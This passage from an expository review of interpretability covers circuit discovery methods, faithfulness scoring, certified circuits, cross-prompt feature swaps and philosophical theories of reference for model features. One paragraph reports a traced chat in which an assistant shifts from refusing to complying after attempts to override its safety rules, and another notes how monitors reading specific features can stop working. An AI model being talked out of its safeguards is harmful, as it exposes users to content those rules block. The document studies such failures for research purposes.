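### From probes to traced circuits

The conversation study used probes, so applying its findings to attribution graphs is an inference. The researchers used labelled examples to find one direction for a broad concept, whereas a transcoder learns millions of features without labels, many of them narrow, like the ones Ameisen and colleagues found in place of a general "say during" feature. A feature that is active only in spiritual advice might keep its meaning throughout the chakras conversation, while a broad feature named "true statement" might not.

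If a broad feature flipped, the graph's edges would still be right, as in the knitting example, but the feature's name would be wrong. Late in the chakras conversation, a graph might show "true statement" promoting "yes", and a reader would conclude that Gemma had classified a false claim as true. Steering with a feature named from short texts would be even riskier, since the same push can have the opposite effect later in a conversation.

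To check this directly, researchers could ask the same question at the start and end of a conversation, trace both answers with the same dictionary, and compare the graphs. No one seems to have published such a study. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) comes closest. It uses Qwen 2.5 7B to analyse a 14-turn conversation from an existing collection of chats. The assistant in that conversation first refuses requests, then complies with them, and finally produces repetitive nonsense, which the researchers traced back through the earlier messages.

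A graph with nodes for every token would have been very hard to read, so the researchers averaged the activations over each message and trained an SAE on the averages. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes to about 1,300, and the researchers selected and grouped the most important ones by hand. The resulting graph connected the repetitive output to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and connected that feature to earlier messages about nuclear weapons and AI safety. With an ordinary SAE, the same method led to features for chemical names and the data format JSON, which didn't explain the repetition.

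The graph shows how earlier messages might contribute to a later one, but its labels are the same in every turn and were not tested to see whether they still fit. Der and colleagues did test the edges by changing features in 300 other conversations and measuring the effects on later features. The edges generally predicted whether an effect would be positive or negative, but they predicted its size less well as conversations grew from two turns to six. The traced conversation had more than 12 turns.

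## Does a circuit found on some prompts hold for others?

The model may handle two similar prompts differently, even if every label in the graph for one is also correct for the other. For example, Haiku's "Texas" features might help it name a capital in one sentence and have no effect on its answer in another.

Most of the evidence comes from methods that look for one circuit for a whole task. The nodes of these circuits are attention heads and MLPs, which are parts of the model, so the results do not depend on a trained dictionary.

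### Finding one circuit for a task

The researcher collects prompts that require the same skill and pairs each with a corrupted prompt that lacks the clue needed to answer. Path patching then gives s_ij(x), the drop in the performance measure M on prompt x when the researcher replaces only the signal from component i to component j with the signal from the corrupted prompt. The average of s_ij over the prompts is the edge's effect on the task. Testing every edge by hand is slow, since even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them.

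Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with automatic circuit discovery (ACDC). It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the signal from the corrupted run. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge and leaves the corrupted signal in place while it tests the others. The remaining edges form the circuit.

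The order in which ACDC runs its tests can affect the circuit it finds. For example, some induction heads can substitute for one another, so ACDC can remove them one at a time with little effect until only one is left. A different order would leave a different head, and both circuits would work. Barez and colleagues list this sensitivity among ACDC's limitations, along with the choice of threshold.

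ACDC also needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once with a first-order approximation:

s_ij(x) ≈ (∂M/∂h_ij) · (h_ij^clean − h_ij^corrupt)

Here h_ij is the signal on the edge, and the gradient is the rate at which M changes with that signal. Two forward passes give the signals, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

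The approximation fails when the response is not linear. Suppose M equals the signal up to 1 and then stays flat, and the signal is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Path patching finds an effect of 1, but EAP estimates 0 because the gradient at 3 is 0. The variant EAP-IG averages the gradient over points between the corrupted and the clean input. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which matches path patching.

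MIB, a 2025 benchmark for methods of this kind, found that a version of EAP-IG performed best on average, though other attribution methods were competitive. That ranking does not hold for every task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared equal-sized circuits on a copying task. In the larger models they tested, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. They point out that EAP-IG scores each edge independently, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect to one another.

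### The indirect object circuit

The best-known task circuit performs indirect object identification, the task used in the alignment-map experiments described earlier. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 Small should complete the sentence with "Mary". In a corrupted prompt, a third name could replace the second "John", so no name occurs twice.

Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit in 2022 by path patching. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it contains 26 attention heads. Three classes of head do the main work:

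- Duplicate token heads respond at the second "John" because the same name appeared earlier.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". (S stands for the subject of the second clause.)
- Name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which contribute more when researchers switch off the main name mover heads. Removing a name mover therefore has less effect than you would expect from its normal contribution.

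A small circuit captures much, but not all, of this behaviour. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) used EAP-IG to find a circuit of 1,000 edges, about 3% of the total, that recovered roughly 65% of GPT-2 Small's performance on the task. Barez and colleagues say circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

That average can hide systematic failures. A circuit that works perfectly on nine of ten equally common kinds of sentence and always fails on the tenth still averages 90%. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the indirect object circuit fails on certain types of harmless input.

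Later work suggests that the task may involve several circuits. As Bayat Makou and colleagues report, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced it separately for each prompt in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The circuits fell into families that depended on the sentence template, such as the order of the names. The same name mover head could receive quite different internal signals in different templates and still perform its usual function.

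### How the test changes the score

Testing a circuit on new prompts first requires a way to measure whether it works. Researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with other values, such as zero, an average, or the activations from a corrupted prompt. An average keeps whatever all the prompts have in common, perhaps that a name comes next, while zero removes that too. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that faithfulness scores are sensitive to such choices.

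Recent results on larger models are just as sensitive to the choice of replacement activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits in models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they used activations from corrupted prompts as replacements, every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. When they used average activations, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and when they used zeros, it fell to near chance in the larger models.

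A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how the test treats edges outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edge from A to head C. A strict test corrupts the signal from A to C. Most studies use a looser test that leaves all of A's output intact because A belongs to the circuit. On the copying task, the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

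The formula for the score can cause trouble too. A common one is

score = (L(circuit) − L(corrupted)) / (L(model) − L(corrupted))

where L is performance, and L(corrupted) is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompt. Wu and Barez applied it to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. On one question, the model's performance was −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, and the circuit's was 0.10. The score was 2.15, as if the circuit had recovered more than twice the behaviour it was supposed to explain.

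Their alternative counts any departure from the model as an error, including better performance, and has a minimum of 0:

new score = 1 − |L(model) − L(circuit)| / |L(model) − L(corrupted)|

The new score on this question is 0, which is more sensible. But the denominator is still small, so even a slight mismatch on such a question gives a very low score.

### Different edges, same computation

The copying experiment tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms. In each prompt, a sequence of unrelated words begins to repeat, and the model must supply the next word, as in A B C D … A B C. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each word was in the training data. They made one set of prompts from each band and a fifth set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per set on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

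The circuits looked specialised. Their overlap was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. At 0.385, two circuits of equal size would share a little over half their edges. The gap is small but statistically reliable, and all five models had one.

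To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges common to all five sets of prompts, added the edges found only for one band, and tested the result on every band. The added edges improved results on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, which suggests that they did little specifically for rare words. Edges shared by most of the sets were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the representations were interchangeable.

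In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. A circuit found on easy prompts may leave out edges needed for harder prompts, even if the method is the same.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pair, depending on a cue. In six of these models, switching off components confirmed that copying and recall relied on different parts, and the test then detected differences in both structure and function. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models was consistent with the copying results.

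But copying random words is a very simple task, and these circuits consist of attention heads and MLPs. Nobody knows yet whether circuits made of features are interchangeable in the same way.

### Guaranteeing that the circuit stays the same

If much of the variation comes from the search, repeating the search should show which parts of a circuit to trust. In the copying study, keeping only the edges that most runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. It addresses one kind of instability, where adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent examples changes the circuit that a method finds.

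The procedure works with any discovery method. It deletes each example from the set with probability p, runs the method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It includes a component in the circuit if the component appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. It abstains on all other components, which are also left out of the final circuit.

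The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, the decisions about components that are in or out remain the same after any r changes to the set of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose someone alters r examples. With probability p^r, the random deletion removes all of them, and the method receives the same data as before. The changes can therefore shift a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − p^r. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as

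τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

and solving for r gives the formula. On this reasoning, the component is sure to keep its majority, but a full rerun on the altered set could still leave its share below τ and lead the procedure to abstain.

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the settings for most of the image experiments, r is 1. Raising p to 0.9 gives r = 5, but then each run uses only about a tenth of the examples, so a strong guarantee requires a large set.

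Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers (ResNet and ViT) and on GPT-2 Small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method for the language model. They recorded the size at which each circuit was most accurate, both on prompts like those used to find it and on prompts from a shifted distribution:

| Task and test prompts | EAP-IG: edges | EAP-IG: accuracy | Certified: edges | Certified: accuracy |
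|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, similar | 30% | 100% | 12.9% | 100% |
| Indirect object, shifted | 80% | 99% | 48.7% | 100% |
| Harder indirect object, similar | 20% | 100% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Harder indirect object, shifted | 30% | 85% | 29.7% | 91% |
| Greater-than, similar | 4% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Greater-than, shifted | 4% | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |

The certified circuits are smaller in every row and at least as accurate. But even when certified, the indirect object circuit needed almost four times as many edges on the shifted prompts, so it still depended on the kind of sentence. The researchers also tuned p and τ for each language task and reported the best settings.

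The guarantee covers only a limited number of changes to the examples. Performance on new kinds of prompts was measured experimentally and is not guaranteed. The guarantee also doesn't show that the circuit is the right explanation, because if a discovery method makes the same mistake on every subset, the certified circuit will have that mistake too. Abstaining did seem to remove some irrelevant parts. For example, the ordinary circuit for recognising digital watches included neurons that respond to hands and wrists, and the certified circuit left them out. Larger language models remain untested.

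### A circuit for each question

Researchers can also handle the variation by finding a separate circuit for each prompt. Circuit tracing does this in a replacement model, while Wu and Barez do it among the attention heads and MLPs of the original model.

The first attempts went badly. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, circuits found for single indirect object prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, compared with 65% for the task circuit. On astronomy questions from MMLU, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama 3.2 1B to do better than edges chosen at random.

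Complex questions may seem to require very large circuits because the search method misses smaller ones. In one case, the circuit found on a prompt failed to reproduce the model's answer to that prompt, while small circuits found on paraphrases of it succeeded. Wu and Barez think gradient noise is partly responsible for the failure. On a single prompt, an edge that contributes nothing useful can get a high score by chance, and averaging over many prompts reduces this effect. Another reason is that scoring edges one at a time ignores their combined effects.

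They therefore generate several candidate circuits and keep the best. On average, a circuit with 1.3% of the edges, about 5,000 in Llama, then recovered roughly 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question. However, choosing the best of many candidates also favours circuits that match the answer by luck. Still, the paraphrase result suggests that when a circuit fails on a reworded prompt, or even on the original one, the model has not necessarily changed its method.

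### Swapping Dallas for Oakland

The most direct comparison of feature graphs across prompts uses the Dallas prompt and its Oakland counterpart. An informal forum post about an early version of the probe-prompting method, which uses extra test prompts to label features, compared the two graphs in Gemma 2 2B. Of 39 features selected from the Dallas graph, 25 (64%) also appeared in the Oakland graph. The overlap was 80% to 92% in the first two layers and 0% to 50% in layers 16 to 22.

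This pattern makes sense because early features respond to words the prompts share, such as "capital" and "state", while late features promote the answers, which differ. The evidence is thin, however, since it comes from two prompts that differ by one city, and the post includes no tests of paraphrases. The 64% also depends heavily on which features are counted. On a broader count, the post gives the same 25 shared features as only 12.8% of the Dallas features.

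In a later version of the project, *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tested whether the features play the same role across prompts. They made graphs for cities in all 50 US states. For every ordered pair of states, they suppressed the features labelled for the first state's city, state or capital and amplified the corresponding features from the second state's graph. They counted a swap as successful if the model then named the second state's capital. They did the same with characters and authors, products and company founders, and paintings and painters.

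As controls, they swapped random features from the same layers, and also the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of labels:

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

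In the controls, strong interventions on other features rarely gave the intended answer, which shows that the labels identify something real. Attention was also free to change during these tests, so the tests do not simply repeat the graph's calculation. The Dallas result from Haiku therefore extends to many states and to a different model.

These percentages are close to the method's best, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of features worked, and the researchers searched for a better strength when the first one failed. The controls also had a search over strengths. Birardi and Paulo can't tell whether the weak results for paintings come from their labels, the graphs or the transcoder. All four domains use the same kind of two-step factual question, so the study does not show what happens when the wording or the task changes more.

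### Circuits across training and model size

A circuit can also change because the model changes. Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed the indirect object circuit and another for succession, as in "Monday, Tuesday", through 300 billion tokens of training in the Pythia models, and compared models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues' summary, the algorithm stayed stable while the components that carried it out fluctuated. For example, one head might stop copying names while another takes over.

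Their copying study found something similar across model sizes. The familiar pairing of previous-token heads with induction heads was almost entirely in the part of the circuit shared by every set of prompts. But that shared part shrank from 65.5% of all the edges found in the smallest model to 15.4% in the largest. Larger models seem to have more interchangeable routes, so a list of edges describes what a model does less well as the model grows.

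### Same parts or same algorithm?

Two circuits can be the same in their parts or in the steps they carry out. Parts are easy to compare by counting shared edges or features, but the count depends on the search method and, for features, on the dictionary. It can also be misleadingly low or high. The copying circuits shared only about half their edges but did the same thing. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, although the tasks are different.

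Researchers can compare the algorithms a model uses on different prompts with interchange interventions, such as swapping California for Texas. Matching outputs would not be enough to show that the algorithms are the same, since Mahaut and Franzon (2025) found that models can produce similar-looking repetition through different internal computations.

Whether two algorithms count as the same also depends on how detailed the description is. "Find the repeated name and give the other one" describes GPT-2 Small's method for every template on which the circuit works. A description that included the signals reaching the name mover heads would separate the templates into families. Both descriptions can be correct, so anyone who claims that a circuit generalises has to say at what level of detail it does.

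What must stay the same depends on how the circuit will be used. An explanation of how a model finds state capitals holds if the steps from city to state to capital recur, even if each state has its own features. A safety monitor that reads a particular head or feature needs that head or feature to keep its role. If further training moves the algorithm to other heads, the monitor stops working even though the explanation remains true.

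## What would make a feature refer to something in the world?

Suppose that Haiku's "Texas" feature appeared in every training run, kept its role throughout long conversations and helped Haiku name the capital on hundreds of prompts. The label "Texas" could still mean that the feature is active on text about Texas, that Haiku uses it to answer questions about Texas, or that it is about Texas itself, the place. Only the last is a claim about reference, the relation between a word or representation and the thing in the world it is about.

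Researchers can gather a good deal of evidence for a feature's name without settling whether the feature refers to the thing named. In 2024, for example, Anthropic researchers found the well-known "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the evidence for the name. The feature is active on many descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and on pictures of it. It activates most strongly only when the input concerns this bridge, so it is not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the Anthropic researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about Claude's physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

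Beckmann and Queloz also explain why a skeptic might not be convinced. Any network that predicts text efficiently needs internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text, so we should expect to find one that correlates with the bridge. The intervention shows that Claude uses this variable, but we would see the same result if the feature were about the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and the words that usually appear with it. Williams and colleagues list among the field's open questions whether language models represent things in the world or only the grammar and distribution of words.

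### Four theories and their tests

According to the causal-historical theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a name refers to the thing it was originally given to, through a chain of people who passed the name on. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence says that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but it was Gödel who did. If Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. The name therefore refers to Peano, even though Luke's one real belief about him fits Gödel better.

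Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with the word "beech", because they defer to others in their community who can tell the two apart.

Fred Dretske's informational theory (1981) bases content on correlation. A state represents what it carries information about, roughly as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that interpretability researchers already follow this idea when they name a unit after the inputs that activate it.

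The theory has trouble explaining how a feature can be wrong. Suppose a feature is active on all 950 passages about Texas in some collection and on 50 about Oklahoma. We would like to say that it is wrong on those 50. But it correlates perfectly with "Texas or these parts of Oklahoma", and if that is its content, it is never wrong.

Ruth Millikan's teleological theory addresses this problem by appealing to a state's function. Some neurons in the visual cortex are active when an edge is in view, and evolution kept them because they carried that information. Their function is therefore to detect edges, and they misrepresent the scene if they are active when there is no edge. For a language model, training would have to take the place of evolution. If training kept the feature because it tracked Texas, its 50 activations on Oklahoma are errors.

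A rough check would be to switch the feature off on those 50 passages alone. If the model then predicted the text better, the activations there were probably errors. If it predicted the text worse, training would have tended to preserve those activations, and the feature may refer to something broader, such as states that produce oil. This would only be indirect evidence, because on Millikan's theory a state's function depends on its history, not on what it is useful for now.

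Conceptual-role theories explain a state's meaning by its relations to the system's other states. Piantadosi and Hill applied this approach to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). On such a theory, a feature means "Texas" because "Dallas" leads to it, because it leads to "Austin" when combined with "capital", and because of all its other connections.

Each theory suggests a different test for the "Texas" feature:

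| Theory | What makes the feature about Texas | How a researcher could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical | A chain of uses that leads back to the state | Follow the training texts back to people who had dealings with Texas |
| Informational | A correlation with Texas | Check that the feature is active when Texas is the topic and not otherwise |
| Teleological | Training kept it because it tracked Texas | Examine earlier versions of the model to see what the feature contributed |
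| Conceptual role | Its relations to other concepts | Trace its connections to "Dallas", "Austin" and "state" on many prompts |

Circuit tracing is well suited to the conceptual-role test and helps with the informational one. The other tests require facts about the past, which are not in any graph of the finished model.

### Two planets with the same texts

An extension of Putnam's best-known thought experiment shows that a more detailed graph would not solve this problem. In the original, a planet called Twin Earth looks exactly like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound from H₂O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water", and nobody on either planet has discovered what the liquid is made of. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the substances that people on each planet have been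 calling by that name.

Now suppose that the people of both planets have written the same texts, letter for letter. (They have also invented computers without learning chemistry, which is unlikely but not contradictory.) Each planet trains a transformer with the same design, the same random seed and the same order of data. Training and tracing are both calculations:

weights = Train(texts, design, seed)

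graph = Trace(weights, transcoder, prompt)

The inputs are the same, so the weights are the same, and researchers who train transcoders in the same way will get the same dictionaries. On the prompt "She filled the glass with", both models predict "water" through the same features, activations and edges. Every patching experiment has the same result on both planets.

If the features refer, and if their reference depends on the environment as Putnam thought it did for words, then the "water" feature refers to H₂O in one model and to XYZ in the other. Because the two circuits are identical, the circuit alone would not determine what the feature refers to, and neither would the full set of weights.

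A similar case could arise on a single planet. Suppose a model learns about a medieval king from a few chronicles. A feature for him might refer to a real man if the king existed, but it would have no one to refer to if a monk invented him. The texts, the network and the graph would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart would require other historical evidence.

The argument depends on externalism, the view that what a word or state refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker or system. An internalist can answer that the "water" features have the same content on both planets, roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes". This shared content is enough to explain what the models do, since they respond identically to every prompt. The internalist can then say that a feature refers to whatever fits the network's description on its planet. On this view, studying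 the network could reveal all the content that matters for explaining its output.

Luke is a difficult case for this answer because the only informative description he has of Peano fits Gödel. An internalist can change the description to "the person my community calls Peano", which refers to the right person. But a researcher would then have to find something in the model that plays the role of "my community", which is harder than finding a feature that responds to lakes.

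The view one needs depends on the purpose of the explanation. The internalist's shared content seems to be enough to predict the next token, but deciding whether an answer is true also requires knowing the referent. For example, both models might give the same high probability to "Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen", even though only the model on Earth would be right.

### Can a model trained on text use words that refer?

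The two-planet argument shows what reference would depend on if models had it, but many people doubt that a model trained on text could refer to anything at all.

An early version of this doubt is the symbol grounding problem, which Stevan Harnad described in 1990. In his example, a person who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, but each string of symbols leads only to more strings. Harnad concluded that the symbols in the AI programs of the time had meaning only because people interpreted them. He proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations that would help a system recognise the objects the symbols stand for.

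Bender and Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They define *form* as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth, and *meaning* as a relation between form and something outside language. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises that something as "especially communicative intent". They argue that a language model cannot learn meaning because it learns only from form.

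Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It has never seen the objects the speakers talk about. Its replies may look sensible, but it does not mean anything by them.

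Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually fail, for example if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction but not against the claim about meaning, because a skeptic can hold that even perfect replies would have no meaning of their own.

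Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a model's input is more than form. They compare Luke's message with a trail that ants happen to make in the sand, in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke's message refers to Peano and the trail doesn't, because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. He refers to Peano without knowing him or being able to pick him out. A model's training texts have the same history, and on this account the name refers to Peano whether or not the model has any access to that history.

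Whether a model's words refer then depends on whether the model belongs to the community in the way reference requires. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, though they think models look more like Luke than like the ants. They consider the objection that a speaker must intend to refer. If this means intending to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case is a counterexample. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that the speaker implicitly intends to use the word as their community does. Young children seem to meet this requirement without being able to explain what a community is, but nobody has established whether language models meet it.

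*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that speakers may still need an intention to refer even if, as externalism shows, they need not know much about what they refer to. Kripke required that a person who learns a name intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. One can therefore accept everything that Kripke and Putnam said about names and still deny that a model's words refer.

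Whether the model's words refer depends on what it takes to belong to a community. If taking part in the community's conversations is enough, the case for reference is good. If belonging requires an intention, we need evidence about the model's internal states, which the argument from the history of words doesn't provide. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside the question of whether the model itself refers to anything when it produces a word that does.

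### Do the internal vectors have content?

The argument about words doesn't automatically extend to features. A printed atlas contains the word "Texas", which refers to Texas, but nothing inside the atlas represents anything while it sits on a shelf. An animal may represent its surroundings without having any words. Labeling a feature "Texas" on a diagram doesn't show that the feature refers to Texas, because the label is a word in the researcher's language and refers to the state whatever the feature does.

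Coelho Mollo and Millière address internal vectors directly. They distinguish referential grounding, which connects a representation to the world, from other kinds of grounding, such as connecting a word to sensory data, other words or a database. These other kinds connect one representation to another, and we can always ask what connects the second representation to the world. They raise this objection to Harnad's own solution. Suppose a device recorded everything that millions of people saw, heard and did, and someone trained a model to continue the recordings. The model would link the word "dog" to images and sounds, but it would still have learned only from records of those people's contact with the world.

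They also deny that structural resemblance is enough to make a vector refer to something. Models' vectors for cities partly mirror a map, but the same structure can match many other things. Three vectors in a row could match three towns along a road, three colours in a rainbow or three people in order of height, so something besides resemblance has to determine that they refer to the towns. Unrestricted alignment maps caused a similar problem for causal abstraction.

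The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for reference. Internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. This combines the informational and teleological theories.

The causal chain between a representation and what it refers to can be long. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain. The patterns in its training texts exist partly because people were describing a world with its own structure.

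The condition about function is harder to meet. During pre-training, a model succeeds if it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on fine-tuning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that include truthfulness, and further training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. They argue that if an internal state survives because it helps the model give true answers, it has acquired the function of tracking the facts, and it misrepresents them when it leads to a false answer.

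One objection is that people can only reward what they believe to be true. If most of them wrongly thought that Houston was the capital of Texas, training would reward "Houston". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* similarly argues that features in a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. As long as those beliefs are true, a state that tracks them and a state that tracks the facts would do equally well in training. Only shared mistakes would distinguish the two states, and ordinary feedback can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

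The objection is weaker if success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention recent robot models whose training connects perception, action and success. A robot that tries to lift a cup either lifts it or doesn't. They also argue, more tentatively, that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may acquire states with the function of tracking the board. We can't infer much about "Texas" from either case, because a chatbot learns about Texas from text and from people's ratings.

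Adding a camera or a robot body to a model is not enough to make its features refer to things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Its training rewards correct pairs, and they see no obvious step that would give its states the function of representing the world accurately. A language model that only translates instructions for a robot has a similar problem if nobody trains it on whether the robot succeeds.

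The teleological account requires a lot of evidence about any particular feature. The "Texas" feature may have formed during pre-training and changed little afterwards. To show that it has the required function, a researcher would need versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, and would have to find out whether the feature survived because it led to accurate answers. The theory also implies that if a random number generator happened to produce Haiku's exact weights, none of the features in that copy would represent anything, although every graph would be the same. Some people reject the theory for this reason, while others accept the implication because the theory allows representations to be wrong.

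Even if features have content, our labels might not express it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may divide up the world in ways that match human concepts only partly, or not at all, because training rewards different things than human life does. In that case, a feature labeled "Texas" might be about something else, with "Texas" being only the nearest English word.

### Which criteria can circuit tracing test?

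Researchers don't have to choose a theory before starting work. Most current theories draw on similar kinds of evidence, and Chalmers groups their principles into information (what causes a state) and use (what the state causes). Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open, so philosophers increasingly combine the two. Harding (2024) adds a third criterion, that an activation counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. Chalmers regards this as a test that any good theory must pass, not as something that determines content.

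Each older method tends to supply one kind of evidence. A probe supplies evidence about information, because it finds activations that correlate with some fact. Causal tracing, which is unrelated to attribution graphs, supplies evidence almost entirely about use. In the best-known example, from 2022, Meng and colleagues located activations that a model needed to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then edited the model so that it said "Rome", and it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But the edit was fragile, and the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome.

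An attribution graph offers evidence of both kinds, since a feature's incoming edges show what activated it and its outgoing edges show what it contributed. Each criterion still has a part that the graph can't reach:

| Criterion | What circuit tracing can test | What requires other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which words and earlier features activate "Texas" | How the training texts came to carry information about Texas |
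| Use | How "Texas" affects later features and the answer, confirmed by patching | Whether the model is dealing with the state or only with words about it |
| Misrepresentation | Whether the feature is active where its label doesn't fit | What training selected the feature to do, which determines what counts as an error |

The information criterion shows the limit most clearly. A researcher can trace "Texas" back through the layers to the token "Dallas" in the prompt, where the graph ends. The rest of the chain runs through the person who typed the prompt, the writers of the training texts and eventually the city, so researchers would have to study it by other means.

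A graph can at least identify possible cases of misrepresentation. If the feature were active on a passage about Oklahoma, the graph would show which words activated it and whether it led the model to a wrong answer. We would also need the feature's history to conclude that the feature was in error and not that the researcher had mislabeled it.

### From concepts to propositions

Even if we knew what each feature refers to, we still wouldn't know what a model takes to be true. Chalmers distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies concepts such as *Golden Gate Bridge*, from propositional interpretability, which identifies attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. The difference matters for safety because a model in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".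 And even once we identify the whole proposition, the model could be treating it as true, as a goal, or as a supposition made for the sake of argument.

Chalmers proposes a long-term goal called thought logging, in which a system would record another AI system's most relevant attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he uses "attitudes" so broadly that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 as its goal. The input to thought logging is a full description of the system's computation together with "relevant environmental facts", so Chalmers, too, doesn't expect the network alone to be enough to identify these attitudes.

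Attribution graphs mostly provide concepts. The graph for the Dallas prompt contains "Texas", "capital" and "Austin", and we read it as "Austin is the capital of Texas" because we already know that. An edge from "Texas" to "Austin" is only a number, which doesn't show that Austin is the capital of Texas.

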